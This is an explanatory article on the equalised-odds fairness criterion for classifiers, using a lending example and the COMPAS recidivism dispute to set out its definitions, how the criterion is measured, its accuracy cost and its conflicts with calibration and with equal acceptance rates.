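# Equalised odds and related fairness constraints in machine learning: definitions, relaxations and accuracy cost

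## Groups, predictions and unequal error rates

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for computer programs that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. It requires a program to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group, whether the groups differ by race, sex or some other characteristic. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed it in 2016. A program built only to be right as often as possible seldom meets the criterion, so some of its decisions have to change, which usually lowers accuracy. Much of the research since then is about how to make the change, how much accuracy is lost, and whether letting the rates differ a little reduces the loss.

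Such a program is a classifier, a rule that takes facts about a person and returns a yes or a no. The facts (income, debts, past payments) are its features, and the outcome it predicts is the label. For a lender, the label is whether the applicant repays, with repayment as the positive label. Machine learning derives the rule from training data, which are past cases with recorded features and labels. In most classifiers, a model first gives each applicant a score, in the simplest case an estimated probability of repayment. The lender then approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

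Accuracy is the share of people for whom the prediction matches the label. A threshold of one half maximises accuracy, a standard result that the textbook chapter *Classification* states for the general case. If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, approval would be a mistake 30% of the time and refusal 70% of the time, so the lender should approve. The same comparison favours approval for anyone whose chance is above 50%, whatever their group. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would set the threshold higher.

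### A lending example

Suppose a lender's model assesses 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups. The characteristic that separates the groups is called the sensitive attribute. 600 applicants in Group 1 would repay, as would 400 in Group 2. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the lender approves the applicant and whether the applicant would repay.

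| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 280 | 760 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 320 | 420 | 740 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
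| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 75% |

The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves, which is 480 out of 600 in Group 1 and 280 out of 400 in Group 2. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, which is 80 out of 400 in Group 1 and 180 out of 600 in Group 2. The model rejects 120 creditworthy applicants in each group, but they make up a fifth of the creditworthy applicants in Group 1 and three tenths of those in Group 2. A false negative denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. A false positive costs the lender money and leaves the borrower with penalties and a damaged credit record.

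Accuracy combines the two rates in proportions that depend on the base rate:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

For Group 2 this gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.70. The overall accuracy of 75% does not show the ten-point gaps between the groups, and the gaps can be much larger even when most decisions are correct. A lender that approved everyone in Group 1 and refused everyone in Group 2 would still be right 60% of the time, with a TPR of 1 in Group 1 and 0 in Group 2.

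The rates also depend on the threshold. Raising it rejects more repayers and more defaulters, so TPR and FPR both fall; lowering it raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. A score no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal, and a more informative score gives a curve that bows towards the corner where TPR is 1 and FPR is 0. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common summary. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

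Each group has its own ROC curve. Group 1's passes through the point where FPR is 0.20 and TPR is 0.80. Since the curve never falls as FPR rises, Group 1's TPR at an FPR of 0.30 must be at least 0.80, whereas Group 2's is 0.70. The score therefore separates repayers from defaulters less well in Group 2, at least in that part of the curve, and moving Group 2's threshold cannot fix this.

The applicants in the table are people outside the training data. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, so its accuracy on that data overstates how well it will do on other people. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of training, as held-out data, and measure accuracy and error rates on those. A real lender, however, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In a study of mortgage lending described by Stanford HAI, a university research institute, the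 economists Blattner and Nelson addressed this problem by checking how well rejected applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

### Why a model trained for accuracy treats groups differently

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the features does not equalise the error rates. Other features carry much of the same information, and including the attribute is not what causes the gaps.

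One cause of unequal error rates is a difference in base rates. If scores are accurate probabilities, their average within a group must equal the group's base rate, so the average would be 0.60 in Group 1 and 0.40 in Group 2 whatever features the lender used. A single threshold is then applied to two different distributions, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are the expected result even when every individual's risk estimate is right. They regard this as a reason to distrust error rates as a test of discrimination, because the rates depend on how people are spread over the whole range of risk, while the threshold determines whether everyone faces the same standard.

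A lower base rate generally lowers both the TPR and the FPR, because fewer people in the group clear the threshold. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports this pattern in US census data. The study trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, which fewer women than men in the data did. On held-out data, the TPR was about 0.55 for women and 0.61 for men, and the FPR was 0.03 for women and 0.11 for men. Group 2 in the lending example has the lower TPR but the *higher* FPR, so its base rate cannot fully explain the differences.

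The features may be less informative about one group. Lenders have little information about an applicant with a thin credit file, and Blattner and Nelson found credit scores less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers. Chen and colleagues call the error that remains for even the best possible predictor "noise", and they looked for places in the census data where it might differ by sex. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. They tentatively suggested that the recorded features explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers. If so, narrowing the gap would require better features, such as a finer division of managerial jobs, because more training data of the same kind would not help.

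Sample size also matters, because a small group offers few cases to learn from and a model that minimises total errors gains little by fitting that group well. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40%. Extrapolating the trend to unlimited data, they estimated that gaps of about 0.04 in the false negative rate and 0.08 in the false positive rate would remain. In their preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised error rates for both groups, since neither model could learn from the other group's cases.

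A group's size and base rate are not reliable guides to its error rate, though. The same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the most accurate predictions. Hispanic and Black patients died at nearly the same rate (10.3% and 10.9%), yet the model's error rates for the two groups differed widely.

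### The COMPAS dispute

Unequal error rates became a public controversy in May 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The program, made by Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), uses more than 100 factors, not including race. For the ProPublica investigation *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. They concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

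The positive label here is a new arrest, so the error that harms the person is a false positive, whereas in lending it is a false negative. A defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend may stay in jail. The table gives the results for black and white defendants, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the base rates, the shares with a score of 5 or more and the accuracies are calculated from them.

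| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Score of 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a score of 5 or more | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Of the people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same risk whatever the defendant's race, so a judge could interpret it without considering race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, re-examined about 5,000 of the cases and found Northpointe's description accurate.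 For instance, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, and the rates were also roughly equal at the other nine levels.

Both sides' numbers were correct, but they used different denominators. COMPAS gave scores of 5 or more to 805 black defendants who were not arrested again. ProPublica divided this number by all 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again, which gives 45%. Dividing it by the 2,174 black defendants who scored 5 or more gives 37%. The same two calculations give 23% and 41% for white defendants, so the program did slightly worse by white defendants on the second measure. The two measures are easy to confuse. ProPublica itself wrote in its published reply to the company that 45% of black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, but the figure for that group is 37%.

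As Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out, when base rates differ, the disparity that ProPublica found follows mathematically from the property that Northpointe defended. Black defendants in the data were rearrested more often, so a score that means the same for everyone has to put more of them in the upper categories, and some of those people will not reoffend. The disparity apparently did not come from poorer information about black defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data, its AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. They then deliberately made the scores of black defendants less informative by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had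 dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

That explains the gap but doesn't show that it is harmless. In ProPublica's reply, the statistician Andrew Gelman observed that a score can be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence and biased from the defendant's. The label is also a problem, because an arrest is not the same as an offence. If the police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, black people will be arrested more often for the same conduct, which distorts both the base rates and the error rates in the table.

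*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set mistakenly included too many reoffenders, and that correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. The share of high scorers who reoffend does change, because it is calculated across both groups.

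Recent work on American credit scores has found the same disagreement. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau records to census data and traced the gaps in scores between racial and income groups mainly to differences in missed payments, that is, in base rates. The study's two tests of bias give opposite results. At any given score, Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than others, so the scores understate the real difference in risk. But among people with the same future repayment behaviour, Black borrowers have lower scores. The Minneapolis Fed's account of the study puts this second gap at more than 30 points on average between Black and White 25-year-olds with spotless repayment records both before and after the score.

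## What equalised odds requires

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, say a predictor satisfies equalised odds if its prediction Ŷ is independent of the sensitive attribute A given the label Y. Among people with the same outcome, knowing someone's group gives no information about the prediction. Predictions can still differ between groups overall, but only because outcomes differ.

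With a yes-or-no label and two groups, the condition amounts to two equalities:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2)

The upper line equates the groups' true positive rates and the lower line their false positive rates. The upper line alone defines a weaker criterion called equal opportunity.

The lending example violates equalised odds on both rates, with TPRs of 0.80 for Group 1 and 0.70 for Group 2, and FPRs of 0.20 and 0.30. To match Group 1's rates, the lender would have to approve 320 of Group 2's repayers instead of 280 and 120 of its defaulters instead of 180, which it cannot do by moving Group 2's threshold.

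The same condition is also called error rate parity, error rate balance and separation. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* uses "separation" for the general condition and "equalised odds" for binary classifiers. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), working at the same time as Hardt and colleagues, coined "disparate mistreatment" in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. This term is broader because it covers a difference in any of several error rates, including the share of mistakes among approved applicants. Equalised odds requires only that the false positive and false negative rates each match across groups.

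### More groups, more classes and scores

With more than two groups, both rates must be the same in all of them. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) extends this to combinations of attributes, so sex and race with two categories each make four groups. Checking sex and race separately can miss differences between these groups. Suppose the TPR is 0.8 for white women and black men but 0.6 for white men and black women, with equally many repayers in each group. The TPR is then 0.7 for women, men, black applicants and white applicants.

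The definition also covers labels with more than two classes. A lender might sort applicants into those who will pay on time, pay late or default. For each actual outcome, the share of people given each prediction must then match across groups. For example, the share of late payers predicted to default must be the same in every group. This makes six independent rates to equalise, instead of two for a binary label. If the label is continuous, such as the amount repaid, the whole distribution of predictions must match across groups at every value of the label.

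A score satisfies equalised odds if it is independent of A given Y. Any given threshold then produces the same TPR and FPR in every group, so the groups have identical ROC curves, and each point on the curve corresponds to the same threshold in every group. Hardt and colleagues distinguish this from the case where the curves match but the thresholds differ. If a lender took a score that satisfied the criterion and added 50 points for everyone in Group 1, Group 1's curve would stay the same, but any common threshold would now favour Group 1. Setting that group's threshold 50 points higher would restore equal TPRs and FPRs. The lending example is harder to correct because Group 2's curve passes below Group 1's.

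### What the criterion permits and rules out

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. It would approve only the 600 repayers in Group 1 and the 400 in Group 2, for a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both. The constraint therefore allows unequal acceptance rates, here 60% and 40%. An imperfect model with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups would also satisfy it, approving 56% of Group 1 and 44% of Group 2.

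The difference can be much larger. In a hiring example from *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), 16 of 20 male applicants and 2 of 20 female applicants are qualified. An employer that hires half the qualified applicants in each group, and nobody else, satisfies equalised odds by hiring eight men and one woman. Makhlouf and colleagues worry that such decisions would perpetuate the gap in qualifications, though they acknowledge disagreement about whether a fairness criterion should address that.

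Useless predictors can also satisfy equalised odds. Approving everyone gives a TPR and FPR of 1 in every group, refusing everyone gives 0, and a lottery with the same odds for all applicants gives a value in between. Equal error rates guarantee equal accuracy only if base rates are equal or the TPR happens to equal 1 − FPR, although Makhlouf and colleagues state the guarantee as a general proposition. Approving everyone, for example, would be right for 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2.

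Equalised odds rules out selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Suppose a lender approves 500 applicants from each of two equally large groups, using credit records in Group 1 and drawing lots in Group 2. The acceptance rates are equal, but applicants in Group 2 who would repay are no more likely to be approved than those who would default. Equalised odds also rules out using group membership as a proxy for the outcome, for instance by giving extra points to everyone in the group with the higher base rate of repayment.

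### Measuring the violation

Real models almost never meet the criterion exactly, so researchers measure how far they miss it. The violation is the largest TPR or FPR gap between any two groups. Fairlearn, an open-source library for assessing models, computes this figure by default. It can instead average the TPR and FPR gaps, or compare each group with the overall rate. Comparing with the overall rate can give a smaller figure. In the lending example, the overall rates are 0.76 and 0.26, and no group is more than 0.06 away from them, although the groups are 0.10 apart.

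Fairlearn also offers a ratio, which divides the lowest group rate by the highest for both TPR and FPR and reports the smaller result. In the lending example, the TPR ratio is 0.875 and the FPR ratio is 0.67, although both differences are 0.10. Ratios are more sensitive when rates are low, since FPRs of 0.01 and 0.02 differ by only 0.01 but have a ratio of 0.5. Ratios also depend on which outcome you count. The gap among repayers has a ratio of 0.875 for true positives and 0.67 for false negatives, while the difference is 0.10 for both.

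Averages need more care. AIF360, a toolkit launched by IBM, has a measure called average odds difference that keeps the signs of the two gaps. For the lending example it gives

½ × [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.70 − 0.80)] = 0

An average odds difference of 0 shows only that the sum of TPR and FPR is the same in both groups, although AIF360's documentation says it indicates equality of odds. A model that was always right about Group 1 and always wrong about Group 2 would also score 0. It would pass Holistic AI's *average_odds_diff* too, which uses the same formula and treats anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable. Fairlearn's developers noticed that differences in TPR and FPR could cancel out when they were adding their own average, and used absolute values to avoid this. One of them advised reporting the two rates separately in any case. AIF360 also has a version with absolute values, called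 average odds error.

Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* defines "average odds" with the sign of the TPR gap reversed. This version detects the problem in the lending example but misses cases where one group has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, as black defendants did in the COMPAS data. The table compares the measures' absolute values, using the rounded COMPAS rates.

| Measure | Lending example | COMPAS |
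|---|---|---|
| Larger gap (the violation) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Average of absolute gaps | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Signed average, AIF360 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Signed average, Fidelity | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Smaller ratio | 0.67 | 0.51 |

### The case for equalised odds

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. By contrast, if repayment rates differ between groups, requiring equal acceptance rates would stop the lender from approving exactly the people who will repay. Hardt and colleagues argue that approving exactly those people can hardly count as discriminatory. They add that equalised odds becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve. When errors are rare in every group, the gaps between groups' error rates must be small.

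The criterion also changes who loses from poor predictions. A lender that knows little about a small group may find it most profitable to refuse nearly all its members, including creditworthy ones, who can do nothing about it. Under equalised odds, the lender cannot take full advantage of a good score for one group while its score for another is poor. It loses money on both groups, and can recover the loss by collecting better data. Since the loss is not proportional to the size of the badly predicted group, collecting better data becomes worthwhile even for a small group.

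Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt this incentive because they equalised the false positive rates in their COMPAS experiment by making the scores of black defendants less accurate. But this would probably not satisfy equalised odds. At the same false positive rate, a score with an AUC of 0.57 should identify a much smaller share of reoffenders than one with an AUC of 0.75, so the true positive rates would differ. A developer could still satisfy equalised odds by worsening the predictions for both groups, and only their own interest in accuracy discourages this.

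### Dependence on the label

All these rates are calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. Suppose 100 of the 600 people recorded as defaulters in Group 2 had in fact repaid, while Group 1's records were all correct. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would have a violation of 0, but it would refuse 100 of Group 2's 500 real repayers and none of Group 1's.

Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing error rates only where reliable outcomes exist. They are wary of doing so in lending and recruitment, where the label may be a past decision by a biased loan officer or manager. Hardt and colleagues likewise call for people who know the field to scrutinise the label. A bank's record of repayment is a better label than a loan officer's approval, but it exists only for people who received a loan.

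Accuracy also depends on these labels, as does any claim that a given score means the same risk in every group. Equal acceptance rates need no labels, but they ignore real differences in outcomes. The practical remedy is to choose a less distorted outcome. In criminal justice, Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using arrests for violent crime instead of arrests for minor offences, since police record minor drug offences very unevenly. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that their labels are correct and say that they chose data sets with true outcomes. Yet one of their examples is whether a person reoffended within two years, which in the COMPAS data means whether the police made an arrest.

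### Different risks under one threshold

Even with perfect labels, error rates depend on how risk varies within each group. Suppose a lender has 100 urban and 100 rural applicants and can divide them into only two classes, those with an 80% chance of repaying and those with a 30% chance. These estimates are accurate for both groups, and the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%.

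| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of repaying, approved | 60 | 20 |
| 30% chance of repaying, refused | 40 | 80 |
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 |
| Defaulters approved | 12 of 40 | 4 of 60 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Everyone faces the same threshold, but the true positive rate is twice as high for urban applicants. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because error rates are affected by people far from the threshold as well as those at the margin.

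Equalising the rates here requires treating rural and urban applicants with the same risk differently. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds approves all 20 of the safer rural applicants and a random 12% of the riskier ones, but only a random 59% of the safer urban applicants. Some urban applicants with an 80% chance of repaying are therefore refused loans, while some rural applicants with a 30% chance get them.

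Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same argument with the Broward County data, where the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best policy were to detain anyone with a risk above 25%, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its discussion of who faces the stricter standard shows.) They argue that white defendants would go to jail at risks that do not justify it, and that black communities would suffer more violent crime, because most victims know their attackers.

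They also show that a group's false positive rate can fall while its treatment gets worse. Suppose prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people, and courts release the new defendants before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The number of black defendants wrongly detained stays the same, but the number who would not reoffend grows, so the group's false positive rate falls.

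Better prediction can reduce the problem. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within an additive margin, a more accurate classifier has less inframarginality, both overall and within each group. If the lender could tell nearly all repayers from defaulters, most estimates would be close to 0 or 100%, and the error rates in both groups would fall close to zero. But this helps little with outcomes such as reoffending, which nobody can yet predict that well.

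A stronger reply is that the estimated risks depend on what information the lender chooses to use. Suppose it ignored everything it knew about rural applicants and gave each of them the group's average, a 40% chance of repaying. The estimates would still be right on average and the threshold would still be the same for everyone, but the lender would refuse every rural applicant. The fall in the TPR from 0.40 to 0 would expose this, while a check for a common threshold would not. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar practice, in which a bank discriminates by scoring people only on their neighbourhood, and they recommend using all the available information. That is good advice for an honest lender, but an outsider often cannot tell what a lender has left out. A gap in error rates is therefore a good reason to investigate, though it does not establish that the lender did anything wrong.

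### One gap, two possible causes

An investigation has to look beyond error rates, because very different processes can produce the same ones. Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint distribution of label, group and prediction (or score). Equalised odds and equal acceptance rates are both oblivious tests. This makes auditing easier. ProPublica, for example, could examine COMPAS without access to its formula. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show what oblivious tests miss.

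In one scenario, a lender uses two features to score applicants from groups that repay at different rates. The first is financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. The second is the language spoken at home, which reveals the group but has no other bearing on repayment. The most accurate score combines the two, in effect adding points for belonging to the group that repays more often. This looks like profiling. A score based on financial activity alone would satisfy equalised odds.

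In the other scenario, the groups differ in wealth, and the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is wealth. Few people would consider this score discriminatory in itself, but it violates equalised odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to subtract points from the wealthier group.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the joint distribution of label, group and score is the same in both scenarios. With the threshold that maximises accuracy, their formulas give a TPR of 0.98 in one group and 0.50 in the other, and FPRs of 0.50 and 0.02. Because the distributions match, no oblivious test can find the profiling score unfair and the wealth score fair. Even an investigator with access to the features cannot make this distinction without assumptions about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore present equalised odds as a way to find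 possible problems, and warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness.

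## Why it conflicts with calibration and with equal acceptance rates

When base rates differ, equalising a lender's error rates conflicts with two other properties that people also call fair. Approved applicants' chance of repaying will differ between groups unless the predictions are perfect, and acceptance rates will differ unless the predictions carry no information.

### Equal error rates, unequal precision

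Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of approved applicants who repay. In a group with base rate p, repayers whom the lender approves make up p × TPR of the group, and defaulters whom it approves make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is therefore

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Solving for FPR gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS results:

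FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their precision must differ too. If the lender in the running example changes Group 1's error rates to match Group 2's, the groups' precision will therefore differ unless their base rates are equal.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved (TPR 0.70) | 420 of 600 | 280 of 400 |
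| Defaulters approved (FPR 0.30) | 120 of 400 | 180 of 600 |
| Precision | 77.8% | 60.9% |
| Acceptance rate | 54% | 46% |

The gap comes from the groups' different odds of repayment before any decision, which are 600 to 400 (1.5) in Group 1 and 400 to 600 (0.67) in Group 2. Among approved applicants, these odds are multiplied by TPR/FPR, here 0.70/0.30, which gives 3.5 and 1.56. Equal error rates make this factor the same for both groups, so the odds in Group 1 remain 2.25 times those in Group 2, however strict the lender is.

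*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives equal base rates and a perfect classifier as the only exceptions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) includes a third, in which a lender never approves a defaulter and so has a precision of 100% in both groups, even if it refuses most repayers. But the default rate among refused applicants would still differ between the groups. If the lender approved 30% of repayers, 49% of the applicants it refused in Group 1 would have defaulted, compared with 68% in Group 2.

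Equal opportunity, which equalises only the TPR, is compatible with equal precision, but *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) points out that the groups' FPRs then differ. With a TPR of 0.70 and a precision of 77.8% in both groups, the lender would approve 120 of Group 1's 400 defaulters and 80 of Group 2's 600, for FPRs of 0.30 and 0.13. At the COMPAS base rates, equal TPRs and equal precision would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

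A calibrated score can have unequal precision across groups at a given threshold, as Chouldechova warns. Suppose approved applicants score either 0.6 or 0.9, and these scores are accurate probabilities in both groups. If most approved applicants in one group score 0.9 and most in the other score 0.6, precision will be higher in the first group. Because calibration does not guarantee equal precision, the conflict between equalised odds and calibration needs its own proof.

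### The proof for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in a group with score s, a share s have a positive label.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.

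Calibration is a more exact version of the property that Northpointe defended in COMPAS. The balance conditions are weaker than equalised odds, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match among people with the same label. Calibration therefore conflicts with equalised odds whenever it conflicts with balance.

The proof begins with the total of the scores. If 100 applicants in Group 1 have a calibrated score of 0.7, then 70 of them repay, and their scores also add up to 70. The same holds at every other score, so the total of all scores in a group equals its number of repayers, and the average score equals the base rate. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so with base rates of 60% and 40%

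Group 1: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

Group 2: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

Rearranging the equations gives two lines, x = 1.5(1 − y) and x = 0.67(1 − y), which meet only at y = 1 and x = 0. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, every repayer must have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0, which means prediction must be perfect. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide and other values of x and y would be possible.

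The argument applies to scores from any source, including a loan officer's own estimates. It also applies to scores that are not probabilities, such as the COMPAS scale of 1 to 10, if they satisfy equalised odds and each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. Replacing each score with the rate of reoffending at that score makes the scores calibrated.

When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets all three conditions, but it doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative score that meets them may not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that one exists only if some informative calibrated score treats Group 1's repayers at least as well as Group 2's, and another does the reverse. A suitable random mixture of the two then treats both groups' repayers equally. If people with identical features must receive identical scores, deciding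 whether a solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one cost

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of equalised odds a calibrated score can retain. They extended the error rates to scores. The generalised FPR is the average score of people with a negative label (x in the proof), and the generalised false negative rate (FNR) is one minus the average score of people with a positive label (1 − y). For a calibrated score,

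generalised FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalised FPR

On a graph of one error rate against the other, a group's calibrated scores all lie on a straight line. The line runs from the origin, where prediction is perfect, to the score that gives everyone the group's base rate. Moving towards the origin lowers both error rates. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, so the lines meet only at the origin.

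Equalised odds would require both groups to have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate (FNR). Pleiss and colleagues instead equalise a single quantity, which can be either rate or a weighted sum of the two. Suppose a lender has calibrated scores with the rates below, wants equal FNRs, and cannot improve its predictions for Group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1 after the change |
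|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised FNR | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Generalised FPR | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The only option is to make Group 1's scores worse. The lender picks some of Group 1 at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 0.60. Doing this to everyone would raise the FNR to 0.40, so doing it to half of them raises it to 0.30. In general, the share who lose their scores is

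(cost in the worse-served group − cost in the better-served group) / (cost if everyone in the better-served group had the base rate − cost in the better-served group)

The scores stay calibrated because 60% of a random sample of Group 1 will repay. But the gap in FPR grows from 0.10 to 0.25. No cleverer method can avoid this, because Group 1's line has only one point for each FNR. A different method could only change how the errors are spread within the group.

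Which group counts as better served depends on how false positives and false negatives are weighted. In this example, the average scores of repayers and defaulters differ by 0.5 in both groups, so by that measure the scores are equally informative. To equalise FPRs, the lender would have to withhold half of *Group 2's* scores. The choice would also matter greatly to applicants, because with a threshold of one half, the lender would approve everyone in Group 1 who was given the base rate of 0.60 but refuse everyone in Group 2 who was given 0.40.

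Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. They equalised the generalised FNR of men and women in predictions of income from census data, but this widened the gap in FPR and increased errors overall. In medical data on 906 adults, they compared middle-aged people with seniors and weighted a missed heart condition three times as heavily as a false alarm. The groups' weighted error rates were already nearly equal, so little had to change, though the two groups still had different kinds of error.

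On the COMPAS data, the method failed to equalise the generalised FPR. Giving every white defendant their group's base rate as a score would produce the highest generalised FPR that a calibrated score can have for that group, but the rate for black defendants was higher still. Withholding information about white defendants therefore could not close the gap. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues at least approximately matched both error rates on all three data sets, but its predictions were no longer calibrated.

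Pleiss and colleagues also proved that equalising two different costs while keeping calibration requires perfect prediction. They call their method unsatisfactory because few people would accept a court or a hospital discarding information about them at random. In most cases, they advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates. Their results support that advice when the predictions can't be improved.

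### Equal acceptance rates

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, whatever the labels. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the difference in acceptance rates is

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

In the lending example, the gap in acceptance rates is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, the difference between 54% and 46%. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan.

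*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants, where 10% of young workers and 33% of experienced workers would repay on time. With a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups, the bank accepts 34% of young workers and 43% of experienced ones. It could accept 30% of each group and keep the TPR at 0.7, but the FPR would then be 0.26 for young workers and 0.10 for experienced ones. The bank could equalise all three rates only by choosing applicants at random.

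Dutch investigators often compare selection rates because they have no reliable labels. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also recommends this comparison for checking whether profiling discriminates. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, show that groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. They recommend looking for a difference in base rates before drawing conclusions from either result. This is sensible, but base rates may be just as hard to establish without reliable labels.

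Better predictions make this conflict worse, because TPR − FPR grows. With a perfect model, the gap in the lending example would be 20 points instead of 8, but the conflict with calibration would disappear. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under demographic parity, however good the data, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. In the lending example, that is 10%.

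Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because a calibrated score has different averages in groups with different base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives the conflicts between each pair of the three criteria from one identity, the law of total expectation.

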